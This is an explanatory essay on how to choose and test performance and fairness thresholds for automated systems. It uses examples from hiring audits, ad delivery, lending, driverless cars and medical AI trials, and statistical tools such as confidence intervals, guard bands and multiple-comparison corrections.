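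A better requirement combines the two ideas by passing a system only if the whole 95% confidence interval for its impact ratio lies above the limit. The interval is roughly the range of true ratios compatible with the test results. The large employer's interval runs from 0.87 to 0.93, so its system passes at a limit of 0.80 but would fail at 0.95. The small employer's runs from 0.33 to 1.47, which is too wide to support any conclusion, so that employer would need to collect more data. Small tests make it harder to pass under this rule because they produce wider intervals.

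### New York City's audits without a pass mark

New York City has required employers to publish impact ratios for automated hiring and promotion tools since July 2023, when it began enforcing Local Law 144. Data & Society's *Response to New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection* describes the law as one of the first in the world to mandate independent bias audits of algorithmic systems. An employer that uses such a tool to screen candidates must have an independent auditor examine it within the year before use, post a summary of the results and notify candidates. The summary gives the ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by the two combined.

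The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer could post a ratio of 0.30 and keep using the tool without breaking this law. But a rejected candidate could cite the posted figure in a lawsuit under Title VII, so employers with poor results have the most reason not to post them.

For tools that produce a score, the city's rules have auditors compare the share of each group that scores above the median, whatever cutoff the employer uses. The published ratio can therefore miss a larger difference at the employer's actual cutoff. Suppose two groups of equal size have bell-shaped score distributions whose averages differ by a fifth of a standard deviation. The published ratio would be about 0.85, but if the employer interviews only the top 5% of candidates, the ratio of the two groups' interview rates would be about 0.66.

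Few employers posted anything in the law's first months. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The law covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" human discretion, and the city's rules define this narrowly. A score counts if the employer relies on it alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to override conclusions drawn from other factors. An employer whose recruiters also read the résumés can decide that its tool falls outside the law, and it doesn't have to publish that decision. The researchers called a missing audit "null compliance" because they couldn't tell whether the employer was breaking the law, used no such tool, or considered its tool exempt.

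The city's enforcement agency had the same difficulty. The New York State Comptroller reported in December 2025 that the agency struggled to identify violations when employers did not disclose their use of AI or post audits, according to a newsletter reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025). The Comptroller's auditors re-examined 32 companies and found 17 instances of potential non-compliance where the agency had found one, according to *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), a compliance guide. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the auditors judged enforcement "ineffective", partly because of how the agency handled complaints. Complaints are a weak basis for enforcement here anyway, because candidates who never learn that software screened their applications have no reason to complain about it.

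Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the agency has promised to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations. More inspections would help, but a narrow definition of scope would still let many employers exempt themselves. A law that required every employer using such software to register it and give a reason for any exemption would at least give inspectors records to check.

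### Meta's housing advertisements

Negotiators sometimes set a tolerance for a single system. In 2022 the Justice Department sued Meta, alleging that its software discriminated in deciding which users saw housing ads. Meta settled and built a "variance reduction system", which adjusts delivery while an ad is running. It compares the people who have seen the ad with the eligible audience, meaning the users who fit the advertiser's targeting choices.

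In January 2023 the two sides agreed on targets for the end of that year, covering the vast majority of housing advertisements:

| Characteristic | Largest variance from the eligible audience | Share of advertisements that must meet it |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | 10% | 91.7% |
| Estimated race or ethnicity | 10% | 81.0% |

These numbers are specific enough for an outside reviewer to check, which is an advantage over requiring "appropriate" performance. They are also fairly lenient. If the 10% means percentage points and half the eligible audience are women, an advertisement meets the target even when only 40% of its viewers are women. Women would then see it at two-thirds the rate of men, which would fail the four-fifths rule. Up to 8.3% of the advertisements can exceed the limit for sex, and up to 19% for race, and a target of this form doesn't restrict by how much.

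*External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (Imana, Shen and colleagues, 2025) points out that the settlement counts impressions, not people, so showing an advertisement to one woman three times counts as much as showing it to three women. The settlement also allows "levelling down". If 1,000 men and 600 women see a housing advertisement, Meta could remove the disparity by showing it to only 600 men, which would not benefit any women. In tests with real advertisements, the researchers found that Meta's system reduced variance but raised the advertiser's cost per person reached, so a fixed budget reached fewer people. They also designed an alternative that reached more people in all groups at lower cost, which suggests that the loss came from Meta's method and that equal delivery does not require it. A limit on the difference between groups therefore needs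 a second requirement, such as a minimum reach for each group.

### Upstart and the price of a fairer model

Meta's targets limit the gap between groups. A dispute at Upstart, a US company that uses machine learning to assess loan applicants, was about how much accuracy a lender should give up to narrow such a gap. In 2020, after a consumer group criticised its use of education data, Upstart agreed with that group and the NAACP Legal Defense Fund, a civil rights organisation, to let the law firm Relman Colfax monitor its lending model. Relman Colfax found that the model approved Black applicants at significantly lower rates than white applicants. The firm then looked for a "less discriminatory alternative", a model that would narrow the gap and still meet the lender's needs.

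Models that are about equally accurate often disagree on individual cases, so a search of this kind has a fair chance of finding one with a smaller difference between groups. The difficulty is deciding what "about equally accurate" means. By the monitor's final report in March 2024, the two sides had reached an impasse over how much accuracy Upstart should be willing to lose. The monitor could recommend a model but could not require Upstart to use it.

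Suppose a lender's current model approves 50% of white applicants and 40% of Black applicants, for a ratio of 0.80. An alternative raises the Black approval rate to 44% and the ratio to 0.88, but the default rate on the lender's loans rises from 5.0% to 5.1%. On 100,000 loans, that is 100 more defaults. If each costs $6,000, the lender loses $600,000. If 20,000 Black applicants apply, 800 more of them get a loan, at a cost of $750 each. A civil rights group might consider $750 a low price and a shareholder might not, but they would be arguing about the same figure.

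If a lender accepts any fairer model whose accuracy is not detectably worse, how much accuracy it gives up will depend on the size of its test. This is the same problem as with "no significant difference", but now in the applicants' favour. In a test with 10,000 loans under each model, a rise from 5.0% to 5.1% could easily be due to chance. With a million loans under each, it is statistically significant. Agreeing on a limit in percentage points or dollars before anyone builds the alternatives would avoid this.

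The Justice Department's reading of Title VII would set the tolerance close to zero. Its Office of Legal Counsel says that an employer that rejects an alternative because it is less effective, more burdensome or more costly has probably acted for legitimate reasons, and that a reasonable dispute about cost or effectiveness is not enough to override the employer's judgment. By that standard, $600,000 would be reason enough to reject the alternative. The opinion is about employment, but the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau also moved against disparate-impact liability in lending with a rule it proposed in November 2025.

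An organisation can set a stricter limit than the law requires. The welfare office, whose tool is 2.7 times as likely to flag an honest young claimant as an honest older one, could decide before the next test to cap the ratio of false positive rates at 1.5 and to accept a loss of up to three percentage points of recall to meet that cap.

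## Setting the performance level a system must reach

The welfare office wants its tool to find 80% of frauds, but nobody has yet given a reason for choosing 80%. The threshold needs an anchor, meaning something outside the system that justifies rejecting a tool that finds only 79%. The usual anchors are the performance of the people or system the tool will replace, the point at which its benefits outweigh its harms, a regulator's limit, the performance of the best available alternative, and the number of errors that human reviewers can catch.

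Carmakers have a formal version of this list in ISO 21448, a road-vehicle safety standard that gives several rationales for accepting a risk, such as matching an established system or reducing risk overall. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) explains that each rationale needs a benchmark, which the developer documents before deriving a pass level. Even so, *In the Driver's Seat* (2026), a study of testing at several companies, found no generally effective way to decide when an automated driving system is safe enough.

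### The people or system the tool will replace

The easiest threshold to defend is the current level of performance, because a tool that makes fewer errors than the caseworkers improves on what claimants have now. The comparison requires the caseworkers' error rates, measured on the same claims and against the same correct answers, but few organisations have these figures.

Using the incumbent's performance as the threshold is too lenient when the incumbent performs poorly. *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) cites earlier studies in which ophthalmologists detected only 33%, 34% or 73% of cases of diabetic retinopathy, depending on the study. The disease damages the retina and can cause blindness. An AI system that detected 40% of cases would beat two of those figures and still miss most of the patients who need care.

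The result also depends on how much of the existing procedure the comparison covers. Fewer than half of people with diabetes get eye examinations as often as recommended. If half attend and specialists find 73% of the disease among those who do, the existing procedure finds about 37% of all cases. A tool in a family doctor's office might look mediocre compared with a good specialist but very good compared with the whole procedure.

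Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues add that a triage tool may be worth having even if it performs worse than the existing procedure, while a system whose decisions are hard to contest might need to perform better than people. They also ask whether a system should be compared with the average human or the best one. This problem is best documented for driverless cars.

### Average drivers and careful drivers

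Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, compares its crash rate with that of all human drivers in the same areas. In 271 million miles of driving up to June 2026, its cars were in 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% fewer than the 3.77 for human drivers. The human figure includes drivers who were drunk, tired or looking at their phones.

Waymo defends this benchmark by saying it shows the technology's effect on the status quo, which a city needs to know when deciding whether to admit the cars. A passenger choosing between a driverless taxi and a sober professional driver needs a different comparison, but Waymo says the public data for it don't exist. In testing before release, the company uses a stricter model, a driver who is unimpaired and watching the hazard. It can't turn that model into a crash rate because nobody knows how many miles such drivers cover.

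Suppose that impaired and distracted driving makes up 5% of miles and causes 30% of injury crashes. All other drivers would then have injury crashes at 74% of the average rate. A driverless car at 80% of the average rate would pass a test against the average driver, yet be more dangerous than an unimpaired, attentive driver. Waymo's cars, at 18% of the average rate, would pass a test against either driver.

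The choice of place matters too:

| Injury crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 0.56 | 1.95 | −71% |
| San Francisco | 0.67 | 6.71 | −90% |
| Los Angeles | 0.86 | 2.49 | −65% |

Waymo's cars crashed more often in San Francisco than in Phoenix, but their reduction relative to human drivers was larger in San Francisco because the human crash rate there is over three times as high. A pass threshold set as a percentage reduction would therefore allow the cars more crashes in San Francisco. That is fairer if the human rate is higher because the streets are harder to drive on than if it is higher because the drivers are worse. The human figures also include a correction for injury crashes not reported to the police. Without it, the overall reduction would be about 74%.

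*Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), an independent comparison by IIHS, a US research institute funded by insurers, supports the main finding. It covers about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. Waymo's cars were in 81% fewer injury crashes than human drivers, and 68% fewer crashes of the kind people would normally report to the police. The reduction in these reportable crashes was only 35% in San Francisco, and in Austin the cars had 4% more of them than human drivers, though the sample there was small.

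The UK government's *Automated vehicles* (2026), a consultation on safety principles, proposes that self-driving vehicles match "careful and competent" human drivers, which it considers a higher standard than the average driver. The government decided against a stricter standard because nobody has defined a measurable one, and because delay would postpone the safety benefits. Officials would look for behaviours such as anticipating hazards and obeying traffic rules, and wouldn't require a particular crash rate. The practical reason is that national collision statistics alone can't show, before deployment, that a vehicle will reduce risk, as *Towards a Universal Evaluation Model for Careful and Competent Autonomous Driving* (2024) argues. The drawback is that two examiners may disagree about whether a car anticipated a hazard, with no agreed number to settle the question.

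### Break-even points and regulators' limits

When a system does something nobody did before, there is no incumbent to compare it with, so the organisation has to judge directly whether the benefits exceed the harms. Net benefit gives a break-even point. If the office considers a missed fraud as bad as nine false flags, any tool with a precision above 10% does more good than harm. A tool that flagged 500 claims and was right about 50 would just break even, while missing three-quarters of the frauds. Breaking even is therefore a sensible minimum for using any tool, but a weak reason for choosing a particular one. The break-even point also depends on estimates of harm and benefit, which often come from the people who want the tool.

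A regulator can set a maximum error rate instead of leaving the choice to others. The same limit then applies to all competitors, and outsiders can check it. But the regulator needs evidence that a single figure suits every place where people will use the system, and such evidence is scarce. *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk* (2025) finds that EU and UN driving rules take human performance as their baseline. The newer UN rules, which UN News (2026) reported in June, require driving at least as good as a competent human's. A session report on GlobalAutoRegs described the draft of these rules as relying more on safety management and monitoring than on strict pass/fail criteria.

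A legal maximum can also mislead when it is set as a rate, because the number of people wrongly flagged grows with the number checked. A false positive rate of 1% means 98 wrongful flags among the office's 9,800 honest claimants, but 10,000 in a crowd of a million. This matters for limits like the one UK police have applied to false alerts from face recognition.

### A fixed requirement: the retinopathy trial

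An absolute threshold is a fixed value that a system must reach, regardless of how well the alternatives perform. IDx-DR was the first AI system that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised to make a diagnosis without a clinician reading the image. In its trial, the system had to reach 85% sensitivity (the medical name for recall) and 82.5% specificity (the share of people without the condition whom the system correctly clears).

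The company behind the system enrolled 900 people with diabetes at ten primary care practices in 2017. Clinic staff with four hours' training took the photographs. Expert photographers then took better ones, which a specialist reading centre graded without seeing the AI's answers. A contractor locked the software and kept the results from the company until the data were final. The FDA had commented on the required performance levels and the trial design beforehand.

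| | Required level | Result | 95% confidence interval | Level the statistical test had to rule out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 85% | 87.2% | 81.8–91.2% | 75% |
| Specificity | 82.5% | 90.7% | 88.3–92.7% | 77.5% |

The system passed, but the table shows that "required sensitivity of 85%" can apply to either the measured figure or the whole confidence interval. The measured sensitivity was above 85%, but its confidence interval extends below 85%, and the formal test only had to show that true sensitivity was above 75%. If the whole interval had needed to be above 85%, the system would have failed on sensitivity and passed on specificity. Anyone who cites the 85% as a precedent should say which meaning they intend.

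The result also depends on how one counts people with missing data. The main analysis left out 33 participants whose images the software couldn't read, ten of whom had the disease. Sensitivity would fall to about 83% if those ten were counted as missed, or rise to 88% if they were counted as found because a clinic would refer them anyway. Another 40 people had no completed grade from the reading centre. When Abràmoff and colleagues assumed the AI was wrong about all of them, sensitivity fell to 80.7%, which is below 85% but still high enough to rule out a true sensitivity of 75%.

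They attribute the 85% to regulatory requirements and expected enrolment, which doesn't explain why missing 15 patients in 100 is tolerable. The figure looks demanding compared with the ophthalmologists' results, but it was well below the 97% that an almost identical system had scored on a laboratory dataset, where the images were easier and the experts graded the same photographs that the AI saw. A requirement of 95%, based on that laboratory result, would have rejected a system that probably finds more disease than many specialists do.

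### The best available alternative

IDx-DR was the first system of its kind, but later systems have competitors. *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* reports that the FDA cleared a second one, EyeArt, in 2020. *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy* (Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues, 2026) reports three trials of another. If one product finds 92% of cases and another finds 85% at a similar price and with no fewer false alarms, a clinic that chooses the second misses seven more cases in every hundred and gains nothing in return.

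Basing the threshold on the best alternative avoids setting a low bar when current practice is poor. However, the AI tool and the alternative need to be compared on the same patients, because scores from separate trials reflect different populations and definitions of a correct answer. The threshold can also be unrealistic, since the best alternative may be a second specialist whom the hospital can't hire.

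European guidelines recommend that two radiologists read each breast screening mammogram, but many countries are short of breast radiologists. The Swedish MASAI trial therefore tested whether AI could replace much of the second reading without missing more cancers.

### Superiority, non-inferiority and the MASAI trial

A superiority requirement means that the new system must be better than the alternative, by more than chance would explain. A non-inferiority requirement means that it must not be worse by more than a stated margin. If R is the new system's error rate divided by the old one's, and δ is the margin, then:

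- superiority requires the upper end of R's confidence interval to be below 1;
- non-inferiority requires it to be below 1 + δ.

Non-inferiority makes sense when the new system has some other advantage, such as lower cost. (Abràmoff and colleagues use "superiority" for their absolute thresholds, meaning superior to a fixed number.)

In MASAI, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard double reading or AI-supported screening. In the AI group, the AI gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. Two radiologists read those scoring 10, and one read the rest. The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, meaning cancers that screening misses and that are found before the next round or within two years of the last one, with a non-inferiority margin of 20%.

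Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity*, report 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. The ratio was 0.88, with a confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. Sensitivity was higher with AI, at 80.5% against 73.8%, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups. Here is how the interval-cancer result would have fared under different requirements:

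| Requirement | Upper end must be below | Result (1.18) |
|---|---|---|
| Superiority | 1.00 | Fail |
| Non-inferiority, 10% margin | 1.10 | Fail |
| Non-inferiority, 15% margin | 1.15 | Fail |
| Non-inferiority, 20% margin | 1.20 | Pass |

The best estimate is that AI reduced interval cancers by 12%, but the data are also consistent with an increase of up to 18%. Whether that counts as a pass depends on the margin. In *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, Lång, Josefsson and colleagues (2023) explain that they chose a margin of 20% by considering "the interplay of screen-reading workload and the number of interval cancers", but they don't say how they weighed the two.

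By the trial's figures, a 20% increase in interval cancers, the limit of the margin, would mean about 35 more per 100,000 women. AI-supported screening saved about 92,000 readings per 100,000 women, or about 1,800 hours at the 50 readings an hour that Lång and colleagues assume. At that limit, there would be one more interval cancer for every 52 hours of radiologists' time saved. Some health services would find that reasonable, since those hours could go to other patients, but a woman whose cancer a second reader would have caught might disagree. The width of a margin is a value judgement because statistical methods can't settle that disagreement.

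Cost also leads researchers to choose wider margins. If the two methods were truly equally good, a 10% margin would have required three to four times as many women. Researchers may be unable to afford a narrow margin, but they should then say so and not present the wider one as a medical finding.

MASAI had an absolute threshold as well. After 80,000 women, the researchers could have stopped the trial if AI-supported screening was finding only 3 cancers per 1,000 women screened. It found 6.1, against 5.1 in the control group. The threshold was suitable for detecting a disastrous failure but would have been a poor standard for adoption, because a method that found 3.5 per 1,000 would have passed while detecting about 30% fewer cancers than standard reading.

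### How many errors reviewers can catch

A system can be allowed more errors if people review its output before it takes effect. Suppose the welfare office will accept at most 100 honest claimants losing their payments in each round of 10,000 claims, and an officer reads every flagged file before suspending anyone. If officers catch a share c of the false flags, the tool may produce at most 100 / (1 − c) of them. The tool's 350 false flags would be acceptable if officers catch 80%, which sets the limit at 500, but not if they catch 50%, which sets it at 200.

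This anchor suits the way many organisations use AI, but the catch rate needs to come from a test. The office could mix files with known answers into the officers' normal work and count how many false flags they clear. The officers should work at their normal pace, since they will catch more errors with an hour per file than with ten minutes. Reviewers also can't correct errors in files they never see, such as the 50 frauds the tool didn't flag.

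A threshold that relies on reviewers to catch the system's errors fails if they tend to agree with the machine, which researchers call automation bias. In the MASAI breast-screening trial, radiologists saw the risk scores and were told to recall women in the top 1% of risk for further tests unless the finding was an obvious false positive. They recalled only 189 of these 490 women, and 136 of those recalled had cancer, so the radiologists were willing to overrule the software. The false positive rate was also the same with and without AI. But 14 of the 16 radiologists had more than five years' experience, and Lång and colleagues warn that people may come to rely on AI too much once studies have shown it to be safe. A catch rate measured in the first month is therefore weak support for a threshold that will stay in force for years.

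### Circular thresholds

A threshold is circular when someone sets it just below the system's current score. The system is then very unlikely to fail, so a pass provides almost no information.

To check whether a threshold is circular, evaluators can ask what it would have been if the benefit-claims tool had found 65% of frauds instead of 75%. If the answer is "about 64%", the threshold was set from the tool's own score. Another sign is that the requirements match the system's own strengths and weaknesses, such as 74% recall and 29% precision for a tool that scores 75% and 30%. The same question applies to xAI's limit on how often its models may answer dishonestly.

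A score close to the threshold doesn't prove that the threshold was circular, however. A team working towards a target of 80% may stop when it reaches 81%, and its scorecard will look the same as one with a circular threshold. The two cases can be told apart by checking whether the threshold was set before the first trial results came in, if somebody recorded both dates.

Current performance is a legitimate minimum when the aim is to prevent regression, meaning a loss of performance after an update. The existing version should already have met an independently justified threshold, and that threshold should still apply. The organisation should also compare each update with the version it originally approved, because if each release may be one percentage point worse than the last, ten releases could lower recall from 75% to 65% without failing a check.

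The choice of test cases matters too. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* compares two versions of a mammography system. The newer one gave its highest risk score to 93.5% of the cancers that screening had found, up from 87.1%. For interval cancers, the figures were 44.5% and 45.0%. A regression check on screen-detected cancers alone would have recorded a clear improvement, although the newer version was no better at flagging the cancers that radiologists had missed. The MASAI researchers plan to store their mammograms so that they can test updated software against the trial's outcomes, which would allow checks on both groups of cancers.

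### The written justification

Whoever sets a threshold should write down the anchor and the evidence for it, the reasons for rejecting other anchors, and the number of people whom the remaining errors would affect. The document should state any margin, who accepted it, and whether the measured figure or the whole confidence interval has to clear the line. It should also disclose what the system had already scored. For the welfare office, this might take one paragraph:

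> In testing, the tool must find at least 80% of frauds, with the lower end of the confidence interval at 70% or higher, while flagging no more than 500 of 10,000 claims. A neighbouring office's tool achieved 80% within that limit in March on our test claims. Our caseworkers found 55% when they chose 500 files by hand, which we consider too low a standard. At exactly 80%, we would miss 40 frauds and flag 340 honest people. Officers caught 60% of false flags in a trial with planted files, so about 136 honest people would still lose a month's payments. The head of fraud operations and the risk officer accepted these figures on 4 May, when the tool had scored 75% in development. They will review them in a year, or sooner if a better tool becomes available.

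## Testing whether the threshold has been met

The welfare office's new rule requires a recall of 80% on the claims in the test and a confidence interval that starts at 70% or higher. The interval estimates how well the tool is likely to do on other claims. If the office had written only "recall must be at least 70%", it would be unclear whether this meant the recall in the test or the lower end of the interval, and some tools would pass on one reading and fail on the other.

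### The score and the confidence interval

The benefit-claims tool found 150 of 200 frauds, so its measured recall is 75%, above a 70% threshold. But those 200 frauds are only a sample of the ones it will face, and it might miss more of another 200. OIML's *Evaluation of measurement data* (2012) explains that an item conforms to a requirement only if its true value lies within the limits. Nobody knows the tool's true recall, so a score of 75% doesn't prove that it meets the threshold.

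A confidence interval shows which true values are compatible with the result. A good method for percentages is the Wilson interval. If r is a possible true recall and n is the number of frauds in the test, the 95% interval includes r whenever

|measured recall − r| ≤ 1.96 × √[r(1 − r)/n]

For r = 0.70 and n = 200, the right-hand side is 0.064. The measured recall is only 0.05 above 0.70, so the office can't rule out a true recall of 70% or slightly less. The interval runs from about 69% to 80%. The tool therefore passes if only its measured recall has to be above 70%, but fails if the office has to be confident that its true recall is above 70%.

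The "95%" means that if the office repeated the test many times on fresh claims, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true recall. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) notes that people often misread it as a 95% probability that one particular interval contains the true recall. With 200 frauds and little earlier evidence, the two readings give almost the same interval.

The paper mainly warns against using the usual textbook interval for small tests. That interval adds and subtracts 1.96 standard errors calculated from the measured score, and relies on the central limit theorem (CLT), which says that averages of large samples follow a bell curve. In the paper's experiments with small samples, these intervals contained the true value less often than they should have, while Wilson intervals and a Bayesian alternative remained reliable. For example, if a tool finds 12 frauds out of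 12, the textbook interval runs from 100% to 100%, as if the office could be certain that the tool never misses one, while the Wilson interval runs from 76% to 100%.

### How many cases the test needs

The same formula gives the size of test at which a score of 75% would be a secure pass:

n = 1.96² × 0.70 × 0.30 / (0.75 − 0.70)² ≈ 323

The office needs about 320 known frauds. At a base rate of 2%, staff would have to label some 16,000 claims to find them. With a smaller test, the tool needs a higher score:

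| Frauds in the test | Claims to label | Frauds the tool must find |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2,500 | 42 (84%) |
| 100 | 5,000 | 79 (79%) |
| 200 | 10,000 | 153 (76.5%) |
| 324 | 16,200 | 243 (75%) |
| 1,000 | 50,000 | 729 (73%) |

Even 320 frauds may be too few, because a tool whose true recall is exactly 75% will score below 75%, and so fail this test, about half the time. To give that tool an 80% chance of passing, the office needs about 640 frauds, or 32,000 labelled claims. A tool with a true recall of 80% would need only about 150 frauds for the same chance, because it is twice as far from the threshold.

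This kind of calculation is called power analysis. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) recommends using it to choose the number of test items where possible. The guidance comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the EU.

To reduce the work, the office could check all 500 flagged claims but only a random 2,000 of the 9,500 unflagged ones. If the sample contained 11 frauds, the office would estimate that the tool had missed 52 in total, for a recall of 74%. But that estimate is based on only 11 cases, and the interval would run from roughly 60% to 85%. The office could also add proven frauds from earlier years, but those frauds were caught, so they may be easier to detect than the rest.

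### Errors that never appeared in the test

Some errors are so serious that the office hopes to see none. Under the rule of three, testers who see no errors in n independent trials can be 95% confident that the true error rate is below about 3/n. The rule works because a system with error rate p has probability (1 − p)ⁿ of making no errors in n trials, and that probability falls to 5% when p is about 3/n.

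Suppose the office's language-model assistant changes claimants' bank details 300 times in testing and never enters a wrong account. Its true error rate could still be as high as 1%, which would mean 500 misdirected payments if 50,000 people changed their details in a year. To show that the rate is below 1 in 10,000, the office would need 30,000 trials without an error. If one error occurred, it would need about 47,000 trials in total.

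The trials also have to be independent, because the office learns little about other requests by testing three hundred rewordings of one. For rare and severe errors, it will often be more practical to add a safeguard, such as asking the claimant to confirm the account before any money moves, than to prove by testing that the system doesn't need one.

### Who should carry the uncertainty

The office can deal with an uncertain result in three ways. It can compare the score itself with the line, pass only tools whose whole interval is above the line, or fail only tools whose whole interval is below it. With 200 frauds and a 70% line, a tool has to find at least 140, 153 or 128 of them respectively. Its chance of passing depends on its true recall:

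| True recall | Score at least 70% | Lower end at least 70% | Upper end at least 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | 8% | under 0.1% | 65% |
| 70% | 53% | 2.5% | 97% |
| 75% | 95% | 35% | over 99.9% |
| 80% | over 99.9% | 91% | over 99.9% |

The strict rule almost never accepts a bad tool, but it rejects a tool with a true recall of 75% about two times in three. The lenient rule accepts nearly every good tool, but also most of those whose recall is five points too low. ISO/IEC's *Uncertainty of measurement* (2012) calls the risk of accepting a bad item the consumer's risk and the risk of rejecting a good one the producer's risk. Reducing both risks requires a larger test.

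Laboratories that test physical products have long worked with this trade-off. ILAC's *Guidelines on Decision Rules and Statements of Conformity* (2019), from the global association for laboratory accreditation, uses the term "shared risk" for simply comparing the result with the limit, because an item that measures exactly on the limit may have a 50% chance of being outside it. UKAS's *Decision rules and statements of conformity* (2023), from the UK's accreditation body, goes further and argues that this comparison alone can't define a valid decision rule. The problem is clearest in small tests. A tool with a true recall of 60% has a 25% chance of scoring at least 70% on 20 frauds, but only a 0.2% chance on 200.

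The usual remedy is a guard band, a safety margin between the required value and the score needed to pass. In the strict rule above, it is the gap between 70% and 76.5%. ILAC also describes a version with four outcomes. With 200 frauds, finding 153 or more would be a pass, 140 to 152 a conditional pass, 128 to 139 a conditional fail, and anything lower a fail. The benefit-claims tool found 150, so it would get a conditional pass. The office could decide in advance that this means a limited launch or a larger test. ILAC expects the parties to agree on the rule before anyone measures, since the same result can pass with one guard band and fail with a wider one.

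According to ILAC, the recipient of a test result specifies the decision rule and takes the risk. That works for a factory buying steel, but a welfare office that accepts a bad tool passes much of the harm on to claimants, who have no say in the rule. Two of ILAC's examples suggest a fairer principle, that measurement uncertainty should count against the accuser. Police must be highly confident that a driver exceeded the speed limit before issuing a ticket, and the World Anti-Doping Agency adds a guard band to its limits before a laboratory reports a violation.

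By that principle, the office should be strictest about false positives and require the upper end of that interval to be below its limit. This requirement is easy to meet here because the test includes 9,800 honest claims, which narrows the interval for the false positive rate to between 3.2% and 4.0%, well below a 5% cap. The office could reasonably take more risk on recall, where a weak tool would mostly lose public money.

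Regulators can also limit the uncertainty directly. Under one rule that ILAC cites, the weights used to check a weighing machine may be wrong by at most a third of the error allowed for the machine. An equivalent rule for fraud tools would require a minimum number of frauds in each test, such as 320. ISO 10576, an international standard on statistical methods, allows a second stage of testing to reduce the risk of a wrong decision. The office would have to plan that stage and its pass mark in advance, because repeating a test until the tool passes is a way of gaming the test.

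Guidance on AI evaluation covers this in less detail. The International Network wants evaluators to report confidence intervals or something similar, but leaves the interpretation of results out of scope. An organisation that follows its guidance would have a well-measured score but still need a rule for deciding whether it passes.

### Many metrics and many groups

Suppose an auditor compares the tool's error rates across ten pairs of groups, and raises an alarm whenever a difference is statistically significant at the 5% level. Even if the tool treats every group alike, the chance of at least one false alarm in ten independent checks is

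1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40%

Real checks overlap because the same claimants appear in the comparisons by age and by sex. This overlap changes the figure, but the figure can't exceed 50%, the sum of the ten separate chances.

The same arithmetic makes it dangerous to let a tool pass on its best metric. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues ask whether a model should have to outperform people on one metric or on all of them. If a tool is no better than people on any of ten independent metrics, and each check has a 5% chance of wrongly finding that it is better, the tool has a 40% chance of passing at least one check.

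Requiring a tool to pass on every metric has the opposite effect. A tool that falls short on recall can pass only if the recall check wrongly passes it, so adding nine more checks can't increase its chances. But the extra checks make good tools more likely to fail. If a good tool has a 90% chance of passing each of ten independent checks, it has only a 35% chance of passing them all. The office can respond by using a larger test or setting fewer requirements.

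Requirements for every subgroup quickly become impossible to meet. With 16 groups of about 12 frauds each, the lower end of a group's interval reaches 70% only if the tool finds every fraud in the group. A tool with a true recall of 75% has about a 3% chance of doing that in any given group. The office could collect extra cases from the few groups that worry it most, or accept a figure below 70% for small groups and say so.

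For alarms, the simplest correction is Bonferroni's, which divides the 5% by the number of checks. Each of the ten checks must then reach significance at the 0.5% level to raise an alarm, which keeps the chance of any false alarm below 5% even if the checks overlap. The correction also makes the auditor miss more real differences. A test that would detect a particular gap 80% of the time without the correction detects it only about 50% of the time with it, and needs about 70% more cases to get back to 80%.

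A milder method, Benjamini-Hochberg, limits the expected share of alarms that are false. It uses p-values, which give the chance of a difference at least as large as the observed one if the groups were really alike. The auditor ranks the ten p-values from smallest to largest and compares the first with 0.005, the second with 0.010 and so on up to 0.050. The auditor then finds the last p-value that is at or below its limit, and flags that difference and all those ranked before it. Suppose the five smallest p-values are 0.001, 0.004, 0.012, 0.018 and 0.040, and the rest are above 0.05. The auditor would raise five alarms without a correction, four with Benjamini-Hochberg and two with Bonferroni.

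*What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026), which examines how factors such as web search affect language models' benchmark results, applies the Benjamini-Hochberg correction to its main tests. It treats the others as exploratory and leaves them uncorrected. This division is sensible if researchers make it before seeing the results. Otherwise, they could label an awkward finding exploratory.

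When an alarm means possible harm to a group, any correction for multiple comparisons also makes it easier for the vendor to pass. The office might do better to keep the sensitive test and respond to an alarm by collecting new data on that group, which will usually reveal a false alarm. A stricter alternative is to require the whole interval for each group's impact ratio to lie above the limit. This rule needs no correction because every group must pass.

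### When the test differs from real use

All these calculations treat the test cases as a random draw from the cases the tool will be used on. Suppose the 200 frauds in the test were 150 cases of undeclared income, of which the tool found 126 (84%), and 50 cases of false identity, of which it found 24 (48%). If false identities make up half of next year's frauds, recall will fall to 66% even though the tool has not changed. That is below the interval of 69% to 80%, which allows only for chance in the sampling.

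Developers try to avoid this with stratified sampling, which gives the test set the same proportions of, for example, men and women as the full data. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues point out that when there are many characteristics to match, developers often match each one separately. The test set can then have the right share of women and the right share of Black patients but too few Black women. They also mention less obvious characteristics, such as the device that took an image.

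A dataset may include several cases from one person, such as photographs of the same patient's skin. If some are in the training data and others in the test set, the score partly reflects how well the model recognises patients from the training data. Splitting the data by patient avoids this but makes it harder to balance image characteristics between the two sets.

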